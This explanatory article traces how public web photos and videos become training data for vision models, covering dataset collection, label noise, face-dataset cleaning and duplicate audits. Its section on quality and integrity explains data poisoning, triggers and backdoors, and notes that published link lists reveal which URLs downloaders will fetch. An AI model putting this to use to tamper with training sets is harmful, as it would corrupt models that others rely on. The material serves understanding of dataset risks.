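# Public Web Photos and Videos as Training Data: Risks to Model Quality and Integrity

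## How public photos and videos become training data

Systems that recognise objects, faces, actions or speech learn from labelled images, clips and recordings. A label is the text attached to each example as the answer to learn, such as a category, name, caption, hashtag or transcript. People wrote the labels for early collections, which kept those collections small. MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, has about 330,000 images. Companies and researchers now also take material and its labels from Flickr, YouTube, Instagram and the wider web, in quantities too large for anyone to look through. The people who post this material decide what it shows and, usually, what text goes with it.

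Training on public photos and videos has worked very well, but it has also raised a worry about tampering. The worry rests on three claims, some of which could be true without the others: that outsiders can place content in a training set, that a little of it is enough to change a model, and that filters miss it. Whether outsiders can place content depends on how the data is collected, which is easiest to see by following a single photo and a single video.

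### One photo

Suppose a woman puts a picture of her dog on her own website and fills in the alt text, the HTML text that a screen reader reads aloud and a browser shows when the picture does not load. At this point she controls the picture, the text and the web address, and nobody checks any of them.

The next step is a crawl, the automatic collection of pages from the public web. Common Crawl, an organisation that has done this since 2008, publishes a snapshot about once a month, and by 2022 each one covered around 3 billion pages. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used these snapshots to build a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. They searched the pages for images with alt text, detected the text's language and stored the image addresses in a database. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

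Schuhmann and colleagues then dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that looked malicious, oversized or redundant. For the main filter they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. English pairs had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. The filter is strict, but it is automated and tests only whether the picture and text match, so a doctored photo of a dog with the caption "my dog" would probably pass.

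LAION, the group behind the dataset, published a table of links instead of the pictures. Each row gives an image's address, text, dimensions and match score, along with the output of automatic detectors for watermarks and sexual content. (LAION withdrew the original table in 2023 after researchers found links to illegal images in it.) A table like this is called a link dataset, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that maintainers do this because storing the images is expensive (several hundred terabytes in this case) and because redistributing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems that a list of addresses mostly avoids.

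The dog's owner therefore still controls what the next downloader receives, as would anyone who took over her web address, and downloaders rarely compare what they receive with what LAION saw. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended the dataset only for academic research, and advised against using it for deployed systems without carefully examining how the resulting models behave.

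### One video

Kinetics, a dataset of human actions from DeepMind, went through much heavier checking. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, drew up a list of actions, such as "climbing tree", and looked for YouTube videos with matching titles. They then ran an image classifier for the action over each video's frames. Google had built the classifier from the behaviour of people who searched Google Images for the same words. The researchers cut a ten-second clip around each of the two strongest responses in a video.

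Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, watched each clip without sound and answered whether they could see a human performing the action. A clip needed at least three yes votes, normally out of five. Every batch of 20 clips included two with known answers, and workers who did badly on those saw a warning. Kay and colleagues kept only one clip per video, which removed about 20% of the approved clips, and then removed near-copies uploaded by different users, which cut a further 15%. They then sorted the clips by how confidently a trained model recognised them and checked the low-confidence ones by hand.

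People watched all 306,245 remaining clips, but they were asked only about the action, so this check would not have caught a small alteration to the picture that left the action visible. The dataset is again released as a list, this time of YouTube addresses with start and end times, so an uploader can still remove a clip by deleting the video. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) reports growth to about 650,000 clips in the same form.

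### Other sources, other labels

Most large collections get far less curation than Kinetics did. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, gathered 100 million photos and videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences, with which owners permit reuse on stated terms. They left out items that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other" but did no other filtering for content. The labels are whatever the users wrote, and about 68.6 million of the photos have user tags. Some photos carry dates in the future because users had not set their cameras' clocks. To get captions from this set, OpenAI researchers Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, kept only photos with an English title or description in natural language, which left about 15 million. Many of the others had titles like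 20160716_113957.JPG.

*YouTube-8M* (Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues, 2016) labelled videos with the topics that YouTube's own annotation system had assigned automatically from metadata, comments, link text and viewers' behaviour. Uploaders influence these labels but don't write them. To measure the errors, Google had three human raters per video list the topics of more than 8,000 videos. The machine labels were right 78.8% of the time, which is close to the rate at which human raters agree with each other on similar tasks, but they covered only 14.5% of the topics that the raters found. Because the videos would have filled hundreds of terabytes, Google released numerical summaries of one frame per second, so the dataset contains no images.

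For faces, the usual label is a name. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *MS-Celeb-1M*, a Microsoft project, by looking up 100,000 celebrities in search engines and keeping roughly 100 images of each. They deliberately left the errors in, partly because the set was too big to clean by hand and partly because neural networks had worked despite some noise before. One picture filed under Steve Jobs is a blend of Jobs and Ashton Kutcher, the actor who played him. Labeling about 30,000 images by hand for the separate test set took the researchers hundreds of hours, and the training set is more than 300 times that size.

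A platform can also train on its own users' uploads. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, used up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images with their hashtags as labels. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images that carried at least one of them, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. They say they took the data essentially as-is. Hashtags work as labels because people add them to make images searchable, so many name something in the picture. Many others do not, such as #repost, which *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) contrasts with #cat. Facebook did not release the images, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that other groups cannot know exactly which ones they used.

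| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | What others can obtain | Items that people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC100M | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Flickr users' titles, descriptions and tags | Metadata with links | None individually |
| YouTube-8M | 8.26 million videos, 4,800 topics | YouTube's automatic annotation | Numerical features of frames | The list of topics; about 8,000 test videos |
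| Kinetics (2017) | 306,245 clips, 400 actions | Video titles, then paid workers | Links with start and end times | Every clip |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | Alt text on web pages | Links with text and scores | Small samples |
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | Celebrity names, through search engines | Thumbnails and cropped faces | Test set only |
| Instagram set | Up to 3.5 billion images | Users' hashtags | Nothing | Possible overlaps with test images |

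Outsiders made nearly everything in these collections, but getting a particular item into a particular dataset is harder. YouTube-8M sampled only from videos with at least 1,000 views. Kinetics required a matching title and three strangers' agreement. For CLIP's training set, Radford and colleagues searched the web for texts containing one of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. Someone who uploads a new picture is therefore mostly guessing whether it will be included. Carlini and colleagues make this objection to earlier research on tampering, which largely assumed that the attacker's data was already in the dataset. Attackers no longer have to guess once a maintainer has published the dataset's web addresses, because anyone can then see which pages the next downloader will visit.

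### What companies take, and why

Mahajan and colleagues chose Instagram because its supply of images is large, keeps growing, and is "free" in the sense that nobody has to pay for labelling. On ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photos into 1,000 categories, their model reached 85.4% accuracy, against 79.8% for the same kind of model without the Instagram images. Accuracy rose by a roughly fixed amount each time they multiplied the data by a given factor. For Kay and colleagues, variety mattered as much as size. An older action dataset, UCF-101, had drawn 13,320 clips from only 2,500 videos, and seven of the clips showed the same person brushing their hair. YouTube offered a different performer, camera and room for almost every clip. Radford and colleagues wanted a wider range of concepts than any fixed list of categories allows, and ordinary captions supply that.

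Companies' practices for their commercial models are harder to establish. In September 2025 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported finding more than 15.8 million YouTube videos, from more than 2 million channels, in at least 13 datasets that companies, universities and research organisations had distributed. Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies* quotes the count. The datasets typically lacked titles and creators' names, so Reisner extracted the video identifiers and looked them up on YouTube, as Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explains. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the caveat on The Atlantic's search tool that companies did not necessarily train on every video in a dataset, because developers can leave videos out.

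The 15.8 million videos are about one in 900 of the public videos on YouTube, based on the estimate in McGrady (2024), *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube*. The selection is far from random. Nieman Lab (2025) found more than 88,000 videos from Fox News channels in The Atlantic's database, and described an internal spreadsheet in which Runway, a maker of video generators, had marked thousands of channels as high quality. A video from a well-produced news or teaching channel is much more likely to be used for training than a typical upload.

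Companies also use datasets that other companies collected. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing collected one named HD-VILA-100M and offered it for download. According to Nieman Lab, Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap then used it in research on video generation or captioning. Each of them inherited Microsoft's choices about what to include. YouTube's terms forbid other companies to download videos for training, while its owner, Google, has reportedly trained its Gemini and Veo 3 models on some YouTube videos. Of the eight companies that Reisner asked about the datasets, only Meta, Amazon and Nvidia replied. No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI* quotes their statements that they respect creators and consider their use legal.

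A 2024 leak gave the most detailed look inside a company. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* drew on Nvidia's internal chats, emails and documents about a video model project called Cosmos. Nvidia collected videos from YouTube and several other sources, and a former employee said staff had instructions to scrape Netflix as well. Some employees raised legal questions about YouTube videos and datasets that academics had compiled for research. Managers answered that they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. Nvidia told 404 Media that it complied fully with "the letter and the spirit of copyright law".

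Lawsuits have since added a little information about training data. In August 2026 a federal judge let YouTube creators proceed with a suit against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), and in October another judge did the same in a case against Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). Neither ruling decided what the companies trained on. Amazon asked a court to dismiss a similar suit over its video model Nova Reel, arguing that the creators' case was "entirely speculative" because they could not link the model to particular datasets (Law360, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*). Whatever the legal merit of that argument, for most commercial models nobody outside the company can say which videos were used for training. That makes it hard for creators to prove use, and equally hard for anyone else to audit what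 the model learned from.

### How a model learns from the material

A classifier is a neural network that turns an image into a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. During training, the computer slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the label attached to each image, and repeats this over millions or billions of images. In the Instagram work, an image with two hashtags had a target probability of one half for each. The label is the procedure's only source for the right answer, so an image tagged #brownbear is treated as a brown bear, whatever it shows.

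Guo and colleagues describe the two forms of face recogniser. One is an ordinary classifier in which each person is a category, and their own model had 100,000 categories. The other turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists, and then compares a new face with a gallery of named ones. A wrong name in the gallery leads directly to a wrong identification, however good the network is.

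CLIP does without a fixed list of categories. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a caption, and training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions. Take a batch of three pairs: a dog on a beach, a red bicycle and a wedding cake, each with its caption. There are nine ways to combine an image with a caption, three right and six wrong. The model computes a score for each combination:

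| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a wedding cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle photo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cake photo | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The score is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j$, where the dot product measures how closely the directions agree and $t$ is a number that the model also learns. Training minimises

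$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;+\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first sum runs along the rows and measures how well the model matches each image to its caption, while the second runs down the columns and measures how well it matches each caption to its image. In the first row, the model gives the dog photo's caption a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0)$, about 94%, which contributes a loss of only 0.07. The loss for the whole table is about 0.13, so there is little left to correct.

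If the website had captioned the dog photo "a red bicycle", that caption, with the same score of 1, would count as the right answer. Its probability of about 5% would give a loss of 3.07. The next adjustment would move the dog photo closer to the bicycle caption and further from the dog caption. In real training, Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs from a set of 400 million, so many correct captions would counteract a single wrong one.

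Once the model is trained, a user can sort images into any categories by writing the category names as captions and having the model pick the best match for each image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of those categories. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with an earlier best of 11.5%.

### Quality and integrity

Training a model on such material can put both model quality and dataset integrity at risk, and people often confuse the two. Model quality is how accurately the model performs on ordinary inputs. Dataset integrity is whether the training data are what the compilers collected and believed them to be.

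YouTube-8M shows that data quality can suffer even when integrity is intact. Nobody tampered with the labels, and Google published their error rates. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues tested one of their better models by letting it name as many topics per video as the reference labels did. Its answers were right 57.3% of the time when judged against the machine labels, but only 30.5% of the time against the human raters' lists. Part of that drop occurs because the human lists are longer, which makes the task harder, and the model's single best guess was right slightly more often by the human standard (69.1% against 64.5%). Still, a model trained on labels that omit most of the topics has little chance to learn when to name the missing ones.

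If a few hundred of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion image addresses now return a different picture from the one LAION originally found there, the dataset has lost some of its integrity, but accuracy tests probably won't detect it. Such changes are usually harmless unless someone has chosen the new pictures with a purpose.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker only needs to control something that the company training the model collects, and doesn't have to break into the company itself. A trigger is a pattern that the attacker picks in advance, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. The attacker adds it to the poisoned training examples and later to the inputs on which the model is meant to fail. A backdoor is the rule that the model learns from those examples, which is to give a certain fixed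 answer when the trigger appears. The model performs as usual on images without the trigger, so its quality looks intact.

Random and deliberate mistakes need separate treatment, even where they look alike in the data. Carlini and colleagues note that large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, while a tiny amount of adversarial noise is enough to produce a targeted error. An attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction, whereas random mistakes push it in many.

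## Mislabelled, duplicated and unusable images

Label noise is accidental mislabelling. For example, a Flickr user may tag a whole holiday album "beach", including the photos of the hotel, or a search for an actor's name may return a picture of his brother. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether similar images get the same wrong label.

Label errors can do more harm when they are concentrated in one wrong class than when they are spread evenly. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 60% of its labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, then out of 1,000 cat photos, 400 are labelled "cat" and about 67 carry each of the other labels. "Cat" is still six times as common as any other label, so a model that learns the most common label for photos of this kind will classify them as cats. If all the errors fall on "dog" instead,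 600 of the cat photos are labelled "dog", and the same training produces a model that classifies cats as dogs.

If a share $p$ of the labels in a dataset with $K$ classes is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the right label keeps a share of $1-p$ and each wrong label gets $p/(K-1)$. The right label is therefore the most common as long as $p < (K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. If every error goes to the same wrong class, the limit is 50%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks can tolerate evenly spread noise up to $(K-1)/K$, meaning that their accuracy approaches the best possible as the data grows.

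Labelling errors can also depend on the image itself. If only 5% of wolf photos are labelled "dog", but these are nearly all the photos of wolf pups, the error rate for the class looks low and the model will still get pups wrong. *Label Noise* (2024) analyses errors of this kind theoretically and finds that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, is close to the best that any method can do in the worst case. Ordinary training can still fail, because no method could learn from those labels alone that the pups are wolves.

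### How much noise a large dataset can absorb

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found strong evidence that size makes up for bad labels. They added increasing numbers of randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still read 91% of test digits correctly with 100 randomly labelled images for each clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so among 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were correct and each wrong digit had about 10. The network learned from that small difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the right category was among the network's five best guesses 70% of the time.

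This works because random wrong labels mostly cancel each other out. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compared the adjustments that single examples would cause to a model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average similarity was 0.52 between adjustments from correctly labelled examples and about 0.001 between those from mislabelled ones. With half the labels wrong, increasing the number of examples per training step from four to eight raised the strength of the combined correct signal from 4.19 to 7.88, but that of the noise only from 1.42 to 2.06.

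Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a billion of their Instagram photos in 2018. They replaced some of the hashtags with others drawn at random according to how common each hashtag was. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. An unknown share of the original hashtags was already wrong, so the true noise levels were higher than 10% and 25%. They concluded that label noise "may be a limited issue" for networks trained on billions of images.

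Newer results support the role of size. Peng and Jin trained classifiers on sets with increasing numbers of random wrong labels and tested them on clean images:

| Training set | No added errors | 50 wrong labels per 100 correct | 100 wrong labels per 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 63.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 57.2% | 45.9% |
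| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

The model trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images, performed no worse even when half the labels were wrong. The slight rise in the last column probably comes from extra training, because Peng and Jin trained the models with noisier labels for longer to give every model the same amount of correctly labelled data.

Rolnick and colleagues held the number of correct labels fixed and added wrong ones, which makes their results look somewhat better than someone scraping photos should expect. If a third of a million downloaded photos are mislabelled, the dataset also has a third fewer correct labels, and they found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. The number of correct labels needed also rises with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels when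 there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Image generators tolerate wrong labels much less well than classifiers do. Peng and Jin trained generators to draw a picture of a requested class, then used a separate classifier to check the results. On CIFAR-10, the picture matched the request 94.1% of the time after clean training, but only 40.6% of the time when half the training labels were wrong. The pictures scored about as well as before on the standard measure of image quality. I think the drop is mostly to be expected, because a classifier only has to find the most common label, whereas a generator imitates the whole collection. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, a faithful imitation will be wrong about half the time. Peng and Jin expect generators that work from full captions to need less clean data, since a caption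 carries more information than a class name.

A classifier's tolerance of labelling errors depends on the right label staying more common than any single wrong one for each kind of image, with enough correct examples for the difference to show. Rolnick and colleagues tested this with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, gradually steering the errors towards one particular wrong digit. Accuracy held up until that digit was almost as common a label as the right one. Peng and Jin, who give the example of wolves consistently labelled "husky", report a "catastrophic" fall in accuracy when they mislabelled images systematically. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that no adversary chose the errors, so their results offer little evidence about deliberate tampering.

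One way to depend less on labels is to train a network on the images alone first. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that networks trained this way are more accurate after later training on noisy labels and better at spotting the errors. But most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers introduced themselves, so it matters what real errors look like. According to *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), nobody before then had studied real label noise in a controlled experiment.

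### Errors in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm estimated how often items of each class carry another class's label, and flagged the items whose given label a trained model rejected most confidently. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged item, or at each of a random sample of flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label.

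On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as its test set, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the set. These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

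The errors were mostly systematic. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but on the mislabelled images larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. A network can only predict a wrong label for a photo it has never seen if the training set contains the same mistake many times, so at least some real errors are consistent, and larger models learn them better. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that a rise of only about 6% in the share of mislabelled images would make the small ResNet-18 network more accurate on ImageNet than the larger ResNet-50.

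Later work roughly doubled the estimated error rate for ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set from scratch, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photo labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a very similar American snake, which the annotators identified by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Volkov and colleagues note that an ImageNet label typically comes from the search query that found the image, which is also how many web datasets get their labels.

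Even a complete relabelling leaves considerable uncertainty about how many labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this relabelling with an earlier one called ReaL. The share of wrong labels is 11.1% according to this relabelling, once unsure cases are excluded, and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

Guo then examined "hard" tests, which researchers build by keeping the images that models get wrong. All 66 classifiers in one group failed on 1,892 ImageNet images, and 61% of those with a settled annotation had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled photos of a single object that no model could identify, which is what a hard test is meant to contain. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this type, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The figure was about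 10% for ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear images after the models had failed, which is no worse than ImageNet itself. When cleaning a dataset, an image that dozens of different models get "wrong" is therefore a good candidate for a second look.

### Wrong names on faces

Large face datasets collected from the web often had nobody checking them, and their error rates are much higher than those of test sets like ImageNet, which paid workers checked. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) took samples of 3.7 million images from Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and 2.7 million from MegaFace, a set of faces from Flickr, and sorted them by hand by whether each name was right, doubtful or wrong. They found that face datasets with more than a million images typically have over 30% noise.

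They then trained the same network on cleaned and uncleaned versions and had it pick out the right person from a gallery with a million strangers. These are the results with the best of their three training methods:

| Source | Version | Images | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Everything, uncleaned | 8.6 million | 74.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Sample, uncleaned | 3.7 million | 70.6% |
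| MS-Celeb-1M | Same sample, cleaned | 1.76 million | 73.5% |
| MegaFace | Everything, uncleaned | 4.7 million | 67.0% |
| MegaFace | Sample, uncleaned | 2.7 million | 63.1% |
| MegaFace | Same sample, cleaned | 1.5 million | 68.9% |

Discarding more than half of the MS-Celeb-1M sample raised accuracy by three points, to within half a point of the accuracy achieved with the full set, which is almost five times larger. For MegaFace, the cleaned sample gave higher accuracy than the full set.

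Wang and colleagues also separated two kinds of error. In a label flip, a photo of one person in the dataset is labelled with the name of another. An outlier is a photo that shows no face, or shows someone who is not in the dataset. Flips did more harm than outliers. This fits Rolnick and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where mislabelled images from a different dataset did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did none.

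The optimistic result about dilution did not hold for faces. Wang and colleagues took clean sets of between 100,000 and a million faces and added one, two or five flipped labels for each clean one. At every size, performance stayed well below the clean result, although the number of correct examples never changed. They suggest that the clean data was still too small for such a difficult task, and that noise is more harmful with 10,000 classes than with ten. The first explanation seems better to me. Evenly spread errors should matter less when there are more classes, and the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was the most tolerant set that Peng and Jin tested. But ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per category, while the face set had about 29 per person, which leaves much less opportunity for errors to average out.

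Cleaning face data by hand is slow. Fifty annotators took a month to produce IMDb-Face, the clean set of 1.7 million images used in these experiments. In a trial of different procedures, volunteers could answer more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions an hour about whether a face belonged to a given person. They were most accurate when they had to find the person in the picture and draw a box around the face, but they could do only 180 to 300 of these an hour. A model trained on IMDb-Face reached 84.1% on the same test, ten points above one trained on the full MS-Celeb-1M. Part of that gain probably comes from the source of the images, since film stills show people in more varied poses than the portraits that search engines tend to return.

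### Narration that does not match the picture

Instructional videos seem to come with ready-made captions, because the person in the video explains what they are doing. HowTo100M, the best-known collection of this kind, has 1.22 million YouTube videos cut into 136 million clips of about four seconds each, according to *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022). Each clip's caption is the speech recogniser's output for that moment.

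Cooks in videos talk about how the food will taste, greet their viewers, tell jokes, and describe a step before or after they perform it. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) quotes an early estimate that about half of the pairs of clips and narration do not line up. The true share may be considerably higher. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, checked every sentence in 80 videos totalling ten hours. Only 30% of the sentences could be matched to anything in the picture, and only 15% were spoken while the matching action was on screen.

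Models learn from this material anyway, provided that the training procedure allows for the mismatch. Miech and colleagues changed the kind of loss that CLIP uses. Instead of treating one narration as the right answer for a clip, they gave the model a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate pairs, made up of the clip $x$ and several narrations $y$ from around the same time, and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of wrong pairs from elsewhere. Training maximises

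$$\log \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{P}} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{P}} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}+\sum_{(x',y')\in\mathcal{N}} e^{f(x')\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ turn clips and narrations into vectors. The sum on top can be large if just one of the candidates fits. If a man sands a plank in silence and mentions the sander five seconds later, the later sentence can supply the match, and his joke in between does little harm. The resulting model beat several others that had learned from hand-labelled videos. Mismatched narration is a fairly benign kind of noise in this respect: the right words are often close by, and greetings and jokes do not consistently go with any particular picture.

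Han and colleagues tried to repair the data. They trained two different networks to predict where in the video each sentence belongs, and moved a sentence only if the two predictions overlapped, which happened for about 30% of sentences. This improved the model's alignment and its later performance at recognising actions. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) largely replaces the original speech, which it finds "severely" misaligned in many places, with short generated descriptions of each step.

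### An audit of a cleaned face dataset

Researchers have cleaned MS-Celeb-1M several times since 2016. One of the refined versions, MS1MV3, has 5,179,510 images of 93,431 identities. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, audited it in October 2026 for faults that earlier cleaning had missed, and then retrained a face recogniser with each fault corrected separately. They looked for five defects:

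- Duplicates. They computed a perceptual hash of each image, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone only resizes or re-encodes the picture. Two images of the same identity counted as duplicates if their codes differed in no more than a set number of places. Chains of matches formed one group, from which they kept the largest file.
- Split identities, where one person appears under two or more labels. They averaged the face vectors of each identity, looked up the five most similar other identities, and kept the pairs above a similarity of 0.70. They then compared up to 20 varied images from each side and required several close matches in both directions.
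- Crop errors. Black padding had to cover a substantial part of the face, for example at least 20% of the box around it.
- Multiple faces. The second-largest face had to be more than 15% of the size of the largest.
- Invalid content, such as cartoons, paintings and statues. They asked a model that answers questions about images whether each picture was a photograph of a real person. An image failed if the answer was no and the model also called it a cartoon, drawing, painting or statue.

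Duplicates were by far the most common problem. With a limit of seven differing places, 799,956 images were surplus copies, or 15.44% of the dataset. There were 1,887 groups of split identities. About 51,000 images (0.98%) had invalid content, about 28,000 had crop errors and about 12,000 showed several prominent faces. The number of problems left after repeated cleaning gives some support to the claim that filters miss things, although nobody had tried to hide these images.

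To measure the effects, Dias and colleagues trained an IResNet-50 for 250,000 steps on each version of the data, twice with different random seeds. They tested it every 1,000 steps on five standard face-matching benchmarks and kept the checkpoint with the best average score. They also recorded how soon training on each version matched the best result from the unchanged dataset. As a control for duplicate removal, they deleted the same number of images from every identity at random.

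| Training data | Images | Average accuracy | Saving in steps to match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MS1MV3 | 5,179,510 | 97.20% | – |
| Duplicates removed, limit 5 | 4,575,329 | 97.22% | Matched in one run only |
| Duplicates removed, limit 7 | 4,379,554 | 97.27% | 23.7% |
| Random removal, same numbers | 4,379,554 | 97.18% | Not matched in both runs |
| Duplicates removed, limit 9 | 4,155,394 | 97.22% | None (–1.3%) |
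| Split identities merged | 5,179,510 | 97.23% | 21.8% |
| Invalid content removed | 5,128,572 | 97.23% | 21.8% |
| All three kinds of unusable image removed | 5,088,730 | 97.19% | Matched in one run only |
| Identities merged, then duplicates removed (limit 7) | 4,357,935 | 97.26% | 24.3% |

The random-removal control, the best part of the study, shows that the benefit did not come from having fewer images and suggests that repeated copies of a photo were slowing the training down. But accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points, or seven more correct answers in 10,000. This gain was measured with two runs per version and appeared at only one of the three duplicate limits. Dias and colleagues also picked the best step using the same five benchmarks they used to report the gain.

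Results are mixed on two further benchmarks, IJB-B and IJB-C, which played no part in those choices. Dias and colleagues measured how often the system accepts a true match at four levels of strictness on each. The model trained without duplicates did better than the original at two of the eight settings and slightly worse at the other six. Merging identities as well made it equal or better at five of the eight. Because these models performed about as well as the original after fewer training steps, I take the audit as decent evidence that removing duplicates saves computing time, but very weak evidence that it makes the model more accurate.

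The five checks also don't test for individual photos filed under the wrong person, the error that Wang and colleagues found most harmful.

### Copies shared by training and test sets

Duplicates can also distort test scores when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A test is supposed to measure how well a model handles images it has not seen, but a model trained on a test image with its correct label may have memorised that label. Let $d$ be the share of test images with a copy in the training set, $a_c$ the accuracy on those images and $a_n$ the accuracy on the rest. The reported score is $d\,a_c + (1-d)\,a_n$, which is too high by $d\,(a_c - a_n)$.

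Such overlaps are likely in web collections because training and test images often come from the same places, such as Flickr, Google and Wikipedia. Mahajan and colleagues searched their Instagram photos for the nearest matches to each test image and inspected the matches by hand. They found copies of 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 0.30%, so copies can have raised their score by at most 0.3 percentage points. Other overlaps are larger. About 5% of the test photos in a standard bird-species dataset also appear in ImageNet's training set, and 1.78% of ImageNet's validation images are in JFT-300M, a private Google collection.

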